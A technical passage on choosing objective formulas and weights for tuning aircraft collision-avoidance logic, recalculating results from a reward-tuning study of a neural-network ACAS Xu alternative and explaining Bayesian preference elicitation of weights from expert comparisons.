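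Fitting a separate surrogate to each objective also keeps trade-offs visible that can be hidden in a total. *How problem formulation shapes simulation-based optimisation of tracked vehicle suspension* (2026) gives an example from hardware design rather than decision logic. When the optimiser minimised total vibration over all roads, the roughest roads dominated the total. When it maximised the speed that the vehicle could sustain on rough roads, the easy roads did not count. Neither design was comfortable in routine driving, and the study then optimised several objectives at once, including comfort on easy roads. *What is the Best Way to Optimally Parameterize the MPC Cost Function* (2022) also keeps objectives separate when tuning a controller that guides a vehicle. It fits one Gaussian process to each objective and uses all of them to choose the next settings to simulate.

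Separate models have drawbacks. Each needs its own kernel parameters, and a rare metric such as the NMAC rate may be too noisy to fit well. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. A setting that alerts more often than predicted will probably have fewer NMACs than predicted, so the two errors partly cancel in the total, and the formula overstates the uncertainty. If the tuning objective is not a weighted sum, the combined score is generally not normally distributed, and the optimiser has to estimate the expected improvement by sampling from each surrogate.

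Reweighting without new simulations also has a limit under both approaches. An analyst who has stored every metric can recalculate the old scores with new weights and refit a single surrogate to them. But the search ran most of its simulations in the region that the old weights favoured. If the new weights favour a different region, the predictions there rest on little data, and the optimiser needs further simulations to check them. Lepird tuned eight penalties over several months and recorded twelve metrics for every design. He changed the weights partway through and continued the search from the designs he had already simulated.

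## Combining the metrics by formula, and why the weights decide the result

Whichever surrogate they use, designers have to choose a formula for the tuning objective and the weights in it. Lepird considers the trade-off ratio between collisions and nuisance alerts difficult to set, because many values seem appropriate and the optimiser may return drastically different designs depending on the choice. The formula matters too, because the four common forms differ in how they handle units, whether a gain in one metric can offset a loss in another, and whether the rate at which one trades off against the other stays constant.

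### The four common formulas

The invented example from earlier illustrates the differences. In 10,000 encounters, the old logic table led to 20 NMACs, 1,500 alerts and 40 reversals, and the new one led to 15 NMACs, 2,300 alerts and 55 reversals. Lower scores are better throughout.

The simplest formula is the weighted sum,

V = Σ wₘ yₘ

where yₘ is the value of metric m and wₘ is its weight. Each weight is a fixed price per unit. If an NMAC costs 200 points and an alert costs 1, preventing one NMAC justifies up to 200 extra alerts, whether the logic already issues 500 alerts or 5,000. A large enough gain in one metric can pay for any loss in another.

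A weight multiplies a metric's rate, so its size alone does not show how much the metric matters. If all three rates have a weight of 1, the old table scores 0.002 + 0.15 + 0.004 = 0.156 and the new one scores 0.0015 + 0.23 + 0.0055 = 0.237. The old table scores better, because lower is better and alerts are far more common than NMACs. It would still score better if the new table prevented every NMAC. Early alerts also bring more reversals, so separate penalties for the two partly penalise the same behaviour twice.

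Dividing each metric by a target value tₘ removes the units:

V = Σ wₘ yₘ / tₘ

Dividing each metric by a target, which may be the performance of an existing system, still gives a weighted sum. Each unit of metric m has a weight of wₘ/tₘ, so the target is part of the weight. With targets of 10 NMACs, 1,500 alerts and 40 reversals and every wₘ set to 1, the old table scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the new one 1.5 + 1.53 + 1.38 = 4.41. If the designer tightens the NMAC target to 5, the scores become 6 and 5.91, and the new table has the better (lower) score.

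The two emergency braking costs of Hierlinger and colleagues also have no units, and both run from 0 to 1. The engineers combined them with a weight of 0.5 each, because all but one of the optimisers they tested accept only a single objective. Equal weights still reflect a judgement about what matters. The safety cost is the impact speed as a fraction of the car's speed when it starts to brake. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a 5 km/h rise in impact speed adds 0.1 to this cost, whether the speed goes from 0 to 5 km/h or from 45 to 50. A 0.1 reduction in the acceptance cost offsets this increase in the safety cost. How much later the car must brake to achieve that reduction depends on the curve the engineers drew to penalise early braking.

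Goal programming scores a design by its distance from a set of goals gₘ:

V = (Σ (wₘ |yₘ − gₘ|)^p)^(1/p)

The designer first has to bring the metrics to a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its target. With p = 1, the formula adds up the deviations from the goals. With p = 2 and equal weights, it measures the straight-line distance from the goals, and each further step away from a goal adds more to the result than the one before. Gains in one metric can still offset losses in another, but no longer at a constant rate, because the further a metric is from its goal, the larger the gains elsewhere must be to offset a further loss.

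Lepird objects to goal programming because designers often have no clear basis for choosing the distance measure or the ideal point. One candidate for the ideal point is the utopia point, which the textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* defines as the point where every objective is at its minimum. No design can reach it when the objectives conflict. An attainable goal has a different problem: the absolute value in the formula penalises a logic that alerts less than the goal as heavily as one that alerts more by the same amount. Designers can avoid this by penalising only results worse than the goal.

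As p grows, the largest deviation increasingly dominates the distance. The limiting case is the weighted maximum, or Chebyshev objective:

V = max wₘ (yₘ − gₘ)

Here the combined objective depends only on the worst weighted metric, so improving any other metric neither offsets a loss in that one nor improves the objective.

With the first set of targets and equal weights, the choice of formula alone decides which of the two tables wins.

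| Formula | Old table | New table | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the raw rates | 0.156 | 0.237 | Old |
| Sum of the ratios to target | 4.00 | 4.41 | Old |
| Straight-line distance from the targets, counting shortfalls as fractions of each target | 1.00 | 0.82 | New |
| Largest ratio to target | 2.00 | 1.53 | New |

The old table meets two targets exactly but has twice the target number of NMACs. The new table misses all three targets by moderate amounts. Adding the ratios favours the old table because its total excess is smaller, while the last two formulas penalise its single large excess more heavily.

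### A compromise that no weights select

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated design, because the design that dominates it scores better. The winner is therefore on the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates. However, some designs on the front do not win under any weights.

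Take three designs with two metrics each, where lower is better: A at (0.1, 0.9), B at (0.9, 0.1) and C at (0.55, 0.55). Neither of the others dominates C, since A is worse on the second metric and B is worse on the first. Give the first metric a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w. The scores are

A: 0.9 − 0.8w

B: 0.1 + 0.8w

C: 0.55

C beats A only if w is below 0.4375, and beats B only if w is above 0.5625. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects C. A shorter proof is that the scores of A and B always add up to 1, so the lower of the two is at most 0.5, which beats C's score of 0.55. The equally weighted maximum does select C, because it is 0.55 for C and 0.9 for A and B. The straight-line distance from (0, 0) also selects C, because it is 0.78 for C and 0.91 for A and B.

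If the first metric represents NMACs and the second represents alerts, A is a logic that alerts nearly all the time and B is one that gives little protection. A designer who uses a weighted sum will get one or the other, and changing the weights only switches between them.

*Multiobjective Optimization* explains this geometrically. For given weights, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and minimising the score moves the line down and to the left until it just touches the front. A line that touches both A and B passes through (0.5, 0.5), so C lies above it. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents an interactive tool for such problems, follows the usual terminology in calling a point on the front supported if some weighted sum selects it and unsupported, like C, if none does.

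According to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a weighted sum with suitable weights can select any design on the Pareto front, though sometimes only in a tie, if the region made up of every attainable combination of metrics and every worse combination is convex. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This holds whenever the set of designs is convex and every metric is a convex function of the design parameters. ACAS X does not meet that second condition, since Lepird describes the relationship between its penalties and its performance as highly nonconvex. Such a relationship can still produce a convex region, so designers have to check in each case whether a weighted sum misses any useful designs.

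When both metrics are being minimised, a weighted sum can miss nearly all of a concave front. *SURF* (2026), a study of how to choose weights that cover a front evenly, used two test fronts, a quarter circle and the curve (t, 1 − t²) with t between 0 and 1. With evenly spaced weights, the weighted sum found only the two endpoints of each front, while the weighted maximum found 16 distinct points. On the second front, the weighted sum is wt + (1 − w)(1 − t²), which is concave in t, so its lowest value is always at one end.

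In an example from *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), the weighted sum has no best design. A designer wants a rectangle with a large area and a short perimeter. Every square is on the Pareto front, whatever its size. With equal weights, a square with sides of length x scores −0.5x² + 2x, where lower is better. The score rises until x = 2 and then falls without limit, so an optimiser that starts beyond that point keeps enlarging the square. Setting the gradient to zero gives the square with sides of 2, which has the worst score of any square.

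A designer who wants every aircraft to carry the same acceptable logic has a reason to prefer C, even though a mix of A and B does better on average. If half the aircraft in a fleet carried A and half carried B, the fleet would average (0.5, 0.5) over many separate flights, which is better than C on both metrics. A defender of the weighted sum could therefore argue that C is not worth having. But half the crews would have a system that alerts constantly, and the other half would have one that barely protects them.

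Even if some weights select a compromise, their range may be narrow. If C improved to (0.48, 0.48), it would win only for w between 0.475 and 0.525, and a designer who tried 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 would miss it. Botros, Wilde and colleagues, who call the weighted sum a conventional approach in robotics, note that evenly spaced weights are often inefficient. They instead look for a small set of weights whose best designs closely approximate the best design for any other weights.

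The Chebyshev objective can reach every design on the front, whatever the front's shape, if the designer varies the weights. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses it for that reason. However, the objective can also return designs that are not on the front, as the tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) warns. A design at (0.55, 0.30) dominates C but has the same maximum, so an optimiser that minimises only the maximum may return either. Adding a small multiple of the sum to the score breaks the tie in favour of the better design.

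### A trained network scored against ACAS Xu

*Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, a tuning study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives enough detail for readers to recalculate its scores. It covers a neural network that learns by trial and error in simulated encounters (deep reinforcement learning) and chooses among nine combinations of horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large uncrewed aircraft, uses separate tables for the two directions because a single table covering all three dimensions would take up terabytes. An earlier network of this kind performed worse than the tables, partly because its developers had not properly optimised its rewards.

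Cone, Owen and colleagues train the network with a fixed penalty for an NMAC and adjustable penalties for issuing an alert, reversing it and ending it. Without the penalty for ending an alert, the network could avoid the reversal penalty by stopping an advisory for one step and then issuing the opposite one.

The team scored each trained network on three metrics and used ACAS Xu's performance as the targets: an NMAC rate of 0.098 per cent, an alert rate of 19.5 per cent and a reversal rate of 0.29 per cent. If R is the ratio of a metric to its target, the metric's score is

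S = (R² − 1) / 2

and the tuning objective is

V = 0.05 S(NMAC) + 0.80 S(alert) + 0.15 S(reversal)

A network that matches ACAS Xu on a metric scores 0. Doubling ACAS Xu's rate scores 1.5 and six times the rate scores 17.5, while eliminating the event scores only −0.5. The team wanted to favour networks that come close to ACAS Xu on all three metrics over networks that excel on one and fail on the others. However, a gain on one metric can still offset a loss on another. A network that never reversed but had twice ACAS Xu's NMAC rate and the same alert rate would still have a total score of 0.

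Because the weights add up to 1, the objective simplifies to

V = (0.05 R(NMAC)² + 0.80 R(alert)² + 0.15 R(reversal)² − 1) / 2

Subtracting 1 and halving the result do not affect the ranking. The optimiser was therefore minimising a weighted squared distance from zero, which is goal programming with p = 2 and a goal of no NMACs, alerts or reversals. ACAS Xu's rates only set the scale, so halving one of them has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying that metric's weight by four.

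### Why alerts received most of the weight

Cone and colleagues gave near-collisions (NMACs) a weight of only 0.05 and alerts a weight of 0.80 because many of the trained networks reduced NMACs by alerting in close to 100 per cent of encounters. They kept revising the weights during the search as they learned which policies the objective favoured.

The formula can be used to estimate the effect of equal weights. A network that alerts in every encounter has 5.14 times ACAS Xu's alert rate, which gives it an alert score of 12.7, the worst possible. NMAC scores can be much higher. They ranged from 9.8 to 29.7 in the five best designs, which had between 4.5 and 7.8 times ACAS Xu's NMAC rate. With equal weights, a network that always alerted and never reversed would have beaten design 46, the winner, as long as its NMAC rate was below about 4.5 times ACAS Xu's. With an alert weight of 0.80, constant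 alerting alone adds 10.2 points to the total, far more than design 46's total score of 1.49.

The constant alerting may have come from the training data. About 40 per cent of the training encounters would have ended in an NMAC if the aircraft had not acted, far more than in real traffic, and the team suspects that this made the networks too cautious. If so, the weights were compensating for a fault in the data and are weak evidence of how the engineers valued an alert relative to an NMAC.

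### Recalculating designs 46 and 124

Of the 147 reward settings in the search, design 46 scored best and design 124 third best. Recalculating both scores from the published rates gives the same values to within 0.001.

| | NMACs | Alerts | Reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 46: rate | 0.605% | 21.7% | 0.780% | |
| Design 46: ratio to ACAS Xu | 6.16 | 1.12 | 2.69 | |
| Design 46: weighted score | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.49 |
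| Design 124: rate | 0.445% | 41.8% | 0.217% | |
| Design 124: ratio to ACAS Xu | 4.53 | 2.15 | 0.75 | |
| Design 124: weighted score | 0.49 | 1.44 | −0.03 | 1.90 |

Design 124 has 26 per cent fewer NMACs and less than a third as many reversals, but it alerts almost twice as often. In design 46, NMACs account for 62 per cent of the score despite their weight of 0.05, because the formula squares their ratio of 6 to get 36. Alerts, with a weight of 0.80, account for 7 per cent.

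A small change in the NMAC weight reverses the order. Let w be that weight, and divide the remainder between alerts and reversals in the original proportion of 80 to 15. The two scores are then

Design 46: 18.45w + 0.60(1 − w)

Design 124: 9.75w + 1.48(1 − w)

Designs 46 and 124 score equally when w is about 0.092. When w is 0.10, design 124 beats design 46, with a score of 2.31 against 2.38. It also beats the other three designs for which the team published results, although one of the remaining 142 might do better with those weights.

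The target has a similar influence. If ACAS Xu's NMAC rate had been 0.07 per cent instead of 0.098 per cent, design 124 would have beaten design 46 with the original weights. An equally weighted maximum of the three ratios would also have favoured design 124. NMACs have the worst ratio in both designs, so the difference in alerts would not have affected the result.

### Unstable training and settings chosen by hand

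The scores are less reliable than these calculations suggest, because the training is unstable. Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each design and kept the best. For design 124, one network alerted in 41.8 per cent of encounters and the other two in 99.99 per cent. The table describes only the first. Design 46's networks alerted in 27, 22 and 19 per cent of encounters. Averaging the three networks would have added 7.3 points to design 124's score and 0.16 to design 46's from alerts alone. The team rejected design 124 and the runner-up, design 52, as unstable. Of the remaining three designs, they chose design 46 because it had the fewest NMACs and reversals.

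The published reward settings show another sign of instability. Setting 124 is almost identical to setting 96, which the team had chosen by hand. Their alert penalties differ only in the fifth significant figure, and their other two penalties match to the precision printed. Yet setting 96 is not among the five best, so its networks presumably scored worse than 2.03, the fifth-best score.

The instability also disrupted the search. The surrogate assigned high uncertainty to regions where the results varied widely, so the expected-improvement criterion kept selecting points there. The team therefore overrode some of the optimiser's choices, testing points along straight lines between pairs of promising settings and using Latin hypercubes to sample near a single promising setting. One of the lines ended at setting 52, where the three networks alerted in 19, 92 and 32 per cent of encounters.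 The result therefore depends partly on the engineers' judgement, and the published results do not separate their contribution from the optimiser's.

Repeating each setting more often would have taken a lot of computing time. Training the three networks in parallel took six hours, and simulating them took up to another six hours on as many as 1,000 processor cores. The team trained one setting while simulating another, but at six hours per setting the search would still have taken about five weeks without interruptions.

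### The final rates

The team had switched off a function that looks ahead for conflicts and allows earlier manoeuvres to save time during the search, but restored it for the final test. The last column below shows the tuning objective calculated from the published rates.

| Logic | NMAC rate | Alert rate | Reversal rate | Tuning objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% | 3.89 |
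| Tuned network (design 46) | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% | 0.34 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.098% | 19.5% | 0.29% | 0 |

Tuning reduced NMACs by 61 per cent and reversals by 75 per cent, but increased alerts by 35 per cent. The tuned network still had 2.4 times as many NMACs as ACAS Xu, 62 per cent more reversals and 11 per cent more alerts.

The team assumed that removing the look-ahead function would affect all networks similarly. The results for the two networks in the final test support this. Restoring the function reduced NMACs by 60 per cent in the tuned network and 54 per cent in the untuned one, and reduced reversals by about 40 per cent in both. The team published no such comparison for the designs it rejected.

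None of these rates can be taken directly as a rate in ordinary traffic, because Cone and colleagues selected the 50,000 test encounters so that half would end in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system. In the full set, only 544 of the first 50,000 encounters do. The rates are also hard to reconcile with each other. If half the encounters require action, a network that leaves an NMAC in only 0.24 per cent of all encounters must alert in nearly half of them, but its reported alert rate is 21.6 per cent. The team may have reweighted the results to match ordinary traffic or counted alerts only in encounters that were not dangerous, but they do not say which. The tuned network would leave about a fifth of the NMACs that occur without any system if they reweighted the results, and about one in 200 if they restricted the alert count.

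The final test also reused the encounters from the tuning, so it may overstate the benefit.

Plots of the network's decisions revealed a fault that did not show up in the metrics. With an intruder 10,000 ft directly ahead, the tuned network immediately ordered a combined turn and descent. The designers of ACAS X prefer to start with either a horizontal or a vertical manoeuvre and add the other only if the first fails to resolve the conflict. The objective did not distinguish between single and combined manoeuvres, so no choice of weights could have expressed that preference. Cone and colleagues suggest penalising combined manoeuvres in the training rewards.

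### The case for weighted sums

Weighted sums remain popular partly because they are transparent. Anyone with the metrics and the weights can recalculate a score, see which metric contributed most and challenge a particular number. Lepird calls the approach intuitive and easy to implement. A designer who doesn't write down weights still has to make the trade-off. *Multiobjective Optimization* points out that anyone who selects one design from several has indirectly chosen a single objective.

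Weighted sums also take little computation to optimise. Any optimiser that accepts a single objective can minimise a weighted sum, and one search produces one design. If each metric has its own surrogate, a weighted sum avoids the sampling that other formulas generally require.

A more elaborate formula may also add little on some problems. *Divide and Learn* (2026), which proposes a search method for large combinatorial problems, uses the weighted sum on its routing and packing benchmarks to show that the good results come from the search method. It switches to the Chebyshev formula for a hardware and software design problem with four objectives, because nonconvex trade-offs are common there. *Multiobjective Optimization* is less favourable to the weighted sum. It recommends optimising one metric and setting limits on the others, which it describes as hardly more difficult than the weighted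 sum and able to reach the nonconvex parts of the front.

Designers can also revise a weighted sum easily. Cone and colleagues changed their weights repeatedly without rerunning any simulations, which let them correct an objective that had been rewarding constant alerting. Fixing the weights in advance would have prevented this correction. But when a team adjusts the weights after seeing which designs win, a good final score is no longer independent evidence that the winner is good. Designers can reduce this problem by inferring the weights from experts' comparisons of designs. They can also report how far each weight can move before a different design wins. The ranking of designs 46 and 124 reverses if the NMAC weight rises from 0.05 to just over 0.09, which is a narrow margin for a weight the team kept revising.

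## Learning the weights from experts' comparisons of designs

A team can use preference elicitation to infer the weights from people's choices between finished designs, instead of revising the weights by hand. Lepird developed such a method for ACAS X in his thesis, and Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer (2015) published it in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization*.

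### Choosing between designs instead of naming a price

Experts can compare two designs without having to say exactly how many alerts one NMAC is worth, and each choice shows whether their rate is above or below a particular value. In the running example, the old table led to 20 NMACs and 1,500 alerts, and the new one to 15 NMACs and 2,300 alerts. Leaving reversals aside, an expert who prefers the new table accepts 800 extra alerts to avoid five NMACs, so one NMAC is worth at least 160 alerts to that expert. If the same expert turns down a third table that avoids two more NMACs but adds another 600 alerts, one NMAC is worth at most 300 alerts, so the two choices together put the rate between 160 and 300.

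Lepird later released his method as a software package, prefeR. According to its introduction on the R Project site, people may have a rough idea of the right weights but find it hard to set them in a way they can repeat and defend.

Lepird also considered standard gambles, which ask whether someone would rather have X for certain or a 50 per cent chance of Y. The answers can reveal the ratio between the utilities of X and Y, but people find such questions harder and make more mistakes. He therefore had people compare X and Y directly and say only which they preferred or that they were indifferent.

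### What multiattribute utility theory assumes

Turning choices into weights requires assumptions about how people choose. Lepird takes his from multiattribute utility theory, which studies how people value trade-offs between competing objectives. The theory assumes that a person shown any two designs either prefers one or is indifferent. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and that indifference is transitive in the same way. The analyst can then describe the person's preferences with a utility function u, which gives a higher number to a preferred design. The last assumption is additivity:

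u(x) = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ)

where each marginal utility uᵢ depends on one metric only. A weighted sum is the special case in which every marginal utility is a straight line.

Real preferences can violate these assumptions. Hardly anyone would care about one extra alert in 10,000 encounters, but many people would care if 800 such increases raised the total from 1,500 alerts to 2,300. Additivity is also doubtful for reversals. Pilots may tolerate 40 reversals among 1,500 alerts but lose all trust in a system that reverses 40 of its 100 alerts. In an additive utility function, the harm of a further reversal cannot depend on the number of alerts.

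### UTASTAR and the answers it ignores

UTASTAR, a widely used elicitation method, finds an additive utility function by linear programming, which minimises a linear total subject to linear constraints. It ranks the observed values of each metric from worst to best. The worst value has a utility of zero, and each step up the ranking adds an unknown increment that cannot be negative. The increments across all metrics add up to 1. If the expert prefers design X to design Y, a constraint requires X to have the higher total utility. Because the expert's answers may conflict, the program can correct any design's utility upwards or downwards, and it looks for the increments that need the smallest total correction.

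The designer does not have to choose a formula for the marginal utilities in advance. However, the resulting function is undefined outside the range of the designs simulated so far, and a successful optimiser will leave that range. Lepird therefore also examined a version restricted to a weighted sum, which applies to any design.

The restricted version still makes poor use of the answers. Suppose NMACs have a weight of w and alerts a weight of 1 − w, and the answers so far require w to be at least 0.4. Every value from 0.4 to 1 satisfies them without any correction. A linear programming solver typically returns a corner of the permitted region, say 0.4. Another answer then rules out values above 0.9, a sixth of the remaining range, but 0.4 still satisfies every answer, so the estimate does not change. An estimate at the midpoint of the range would have moved from 0.70 to 0.65.

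An answer generally changes the solution only if it contradicts the current one. Lepird found that only a small percentage of answers reduced the error in a typical run. He could have added a penalty for departing from the designer's initial guess, but its size would also have had to be set, and designers have even less intuition for that than for the weights.

### A probability for each answer

Lepird's own method represents uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution that each answer can change. The objective is a weighted sum u(x) = pᵀx, where p is the column of weights and x is the column of metrics, with larger values being better. He assumes that an expert draws a new p for each answer from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then applies it without error. The mean describes the expert's underlying priorities, and Σ describes how much the weights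 vary from one answer to the next.

Let d = x − y be the difference between the two designs. The expert prefers X if pᵀd is positive. Since pᵀd is normally distributed with mean μᵀd and variance dᵀΣd,

P(expert prefers X) = Φ(μᵀd / √(dᵀΣd))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The thesis leaves out the square root and so divides by the variance, whereas standardising requires the standard deviation. The package's source code, *R/likelihood.R* (2022), uses the correct form. The difference matters. If two designs were twice as far apart on every metric, the thesis formula would halve the number inside Φ, so experts would become less reliable as the designs became easier to tell apart. In the correct formula, doubling d has no effect.

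For indifference, Lepird requires the two utilities to be within some distance ε of each other:

P(expert is indifferent) = Φ((μᵀd + ε) / √(dᵀΣd)) − Φ((μᵀd − ε) / √(dᵀΣd))

The thesis sets ε to half the variance after some experimentation, but the code fixes it at 0.5, so users of the package have to scale their utilities to suit that value. Under this rule indifference is not transitive, which is more realistic than the transitive indifference assumed in the theory. However, the probabilities of preferring X and preferring Y already add up to 1, so including the probability of indifference takes the total above 1. A consistent version would count X as preferred only if its advantage exceeded ε, which replaces μᵀd with μᵀd − ε in the first formula.

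Bayes' rule combines the answers with a prior distribution, which describes what the designer believed about μ beforehand:

P(μ | answers) ∝ P(μ) · Π P(answer | μ)

The product runs over all answers received so far. Lepird often uses an exponential prior for each weight, with the designer's guess as its mean. This keeps every weight positive, so no set of answers can lead to the conclusion that more NMACs are better.

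The logarithm of Φ is concave (it curves downwards everywhere), and for a fixed Σ the expression inside Φ is linear in μ. Each choice between X and Y therefore adds a concave term to the logarithm of the posterior. Lepird proves the same for indifference. If the logarithm of the prior is also concave, the whole posterior on the left is log-concave, so an ordinary gradient method can find the most probable weights without getting stuck at a lower local peak. The proof also works with the square root restored.

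A normal prior guarantees a single best set of weights. Lepird claims the same for the exponential prior, but the logarithm of an exponential density is linear, so it is not strictly concave. With few answers and many metrics, many sets of weights can therefore tie for most probable. Using the posterior mean instead, as Lepird did for ACAS X, avoids this problem.

### One update with two metrics

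The running example shows how a single answer changes the weights. With both metrics divided by the earlier targets of 10 NMACs and 1,500 alerts, the new table is better by 0.50 on NMACs and worse by 0.533 on alerts, so d = (0.50, −0.533). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose μ has only three possible values, all equally likely at first, each weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the expert must choose one of the tables.

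With equal weights, the average advantage of the new table is 0.50 × 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.533 = −0.017. Its standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.50² + 0.533²) = 0.146. The expert therefore chooses the new table with probability Φ(−0.11), or 0.45.

| Weights for NMACs and alerts | Probability before | Chance of choosing the new table | Probability after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
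| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 1. The expected weight for NMACs rises from 0.50 to 0.66. With the variance in the denominator, it would have risen to 0.71, because the answer would have seemed more reliable than it was.

In a real application, μ can take any value. The analyst either searches for the peak of the posterior or draws random samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which requires knowing the posterior only up to a constant factor. Lepird found that a simple version of this method performed well with up to twelve weights.

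### Choosing the next question

Some questions are much more useful than others. Lepird measures uncertainty about the weights by entropy, which for a list of probabilities qₖ is −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ, and chooses the question with the lowest expected entropy after the answer:

Expected entropy = Σ P(answer) · H(weights | answer)

where H is the entropy of the updated distribution and the sum runs over the possible answers.

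In the example above, three equally likely sets of weights have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Asking about the old and new tables reduces it to 1.08 bits on average. Asking about two designs where one is better by 0.50 on both metrics would leave it at 1.58 bits, because all three sets of weights give each answer the same probability.

For a weighted sum and 100 candidate questions, the calculation takes about ten seconds on a four-core computer. It simulates the posterior once for each possible answer to each question. According to the R Project's *R Package for Pairwise Preference Elicitation*, the released software ignores indifference at this step because including it would add 50 per cent to the running time without much gain.

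This procedure looks only one question ahead. Boutilier had previously tried to plan the entire sequence of questions as a decision process in which the person's utility function was the hidden state. Lepird reports that choosing among seven items this way took over seven hours of computation in advance, and that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

Other methods choose the question that should most improve the final decision. Lepird could not do this because calculating that improvement requires knowing the metrics of every design the optimiser might find. He limited his questions to designs the simulator had already evaluated, so experts never had to compare impossible ones.

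### Tests with simulated experts

Lepird first tested the method on an artificial problem with known weights of 5, −1 and 2. He generated 100 designs with three metrics each, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and used a program to answer the questions. Since multiplying all weights by the same positive number does not change any choice, he measured error as the angle between the estimated and the true weights. If the attainable designs formed a sphere, an error of 10 degrees would reduce utility by 1.5 per cent from the best attainable, and an error of 40 degrees would reduce it by 23 per cent.

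He compared four procedures. Three used his Bayesian model but chose questions differently: one at random, one by lowest expected entropy, and one by comparing the apparent best design with the design most likely to beat it. The fourth used UTASTAR, restricted to a weighted sum, with random questions. Each procedure asked up to 50 questions, and he repeated every test 100 times.

When the simulated expert made no mistakes, entropy-based questions gave the smallest errors, followed by the Bayesian model with random questions and then UTASTAR. Lepird checked this order by resampling the results 10,000 times. The entropy-based questions did no better than random ones in 1.4 per cent of the samples, and the Bayesian model with random questions did no better than UTASTAR in 0.5 per cent. Always including the apparent best design gave the worst results, because comparing two lower-ranked designs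 often gives more information about the weights.

The second simulated expert made mistakes. If Δ is the true difference in utility, this expert was indifferent with probability exp(−0.1|Δ|), and otherwise preferred the better design with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−|Δ|)). Entropy-based questions again worked best, followed by random questions and then comparisons with the apparent best design. UTASTAR did only slightly better than guessing the weights at random and eventually stopped improving. Contradictory answers kept the set of permissible weights from shrinking.

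The second expert was extremely indecisive. The best and worst possible designs in this test differ by 8 units of utility, yet by the formula above the expert would call them equal 45 per cent of the time. Most pairs are much closer, so most of the answers would have been "indifferent". UTASTAR's poor result may be due more to these settings than to the kind of mistakes real experts make. The tests also favoured the Bayesian model because the true utility was a weighted sum, as the model assumed.

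### Asking aviation experts about ACAS X

For ACAS X, Lepird transformed each metric before weighting it:

V = Σ pᵢ exp((metricᵢ / targetᵢ)²)

He calls this a utility function, but it is printed without a minus sign, so it grows as a metric gets worse and should be minimised rather than maximised. A metric at its target contributes 2.7 times its weight, and one at twice its target contributes 55 times. The total is still linear in the weights, so the elicitation method applies to the transformed metrics once their signs are reversed.

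In a small test, Lepird varied two parameters and measured only NMACs and alerts. The search began with 50 evaluations, using weights of 0.990 for NMACs and 0.010 for alerts. An expert then compared some of the designs, looking for a suitable balance between safety and everyday usability. The weights inferred from these comparisons were 0.508 for NMACs and 0.492 for alerts. Lepird continued the search twice from the same 50 designs, with 50 more evaluations under the old weights and 50 under the new ones. The search under the old weights concentrated on safety and gave too little weight to alerts, while the search under the new ones produced designs closer to what the expert wanted. Because both searches had the same starting point and number of evaluations, the difference is good evidence that the new weights redirected the search, but it comes from only one expert and one run.

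The full optimisation had twelve metrics, which Lepird did not name because the trade-offs were sensitive. He set the first weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. He then showed five of the best designs to the FAA, its European counterpart in air traffic research (SESAR), potential manufacturers and pilot associations. They stated preferences between the designs and commented on them, but Lepird used only the preferences to calculate the weights. The comments were that metrics 1 and 2 were better than expected, that metrics 3 and 4 should improve, if necessary at the expense of the first two, and that metric 12 needed improvement.

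| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Mean value before | Mean value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 2.567 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.566 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 2.227 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.228 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 |
| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 |
| 5 | 0.1050 | 0.0771 | 0.1097 | 0.1265 |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 7 | 0.0350 | 0.0385 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 |
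| 8 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | 0.0426 | 0.0295 |
| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 |
| 10 | 0.0300 | 0.0470 | 0.6461 | 0.6298 |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The new weights matched the comments, falling for metrics 1 and 2 and rising for metrics 3, 4 and 12. The search that followed improved metric 3 by 6 per cent, metric 4 by 8 per cent and metric 12 by 3 per cent, while hardly changing metrics 1 and 2. Lepird writes that the programme's sponsors were satisfied with the balance of the new designs and that he has since repeated the procedure several times. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) also mentions that the developers of ACAS X used preference learning to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

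The changes in the other metrics matched the new weights less closely. Two of the seven metrics whose weights rose got worse, including metric 6, whose weight had increased almost sevenfold. Metric 11 fell by 90 per cent although its weight had been halved. That could be a real side effect, or a decimal point may be misplaced in the thesis, since a value of 0.123 would be in line with the other changes.

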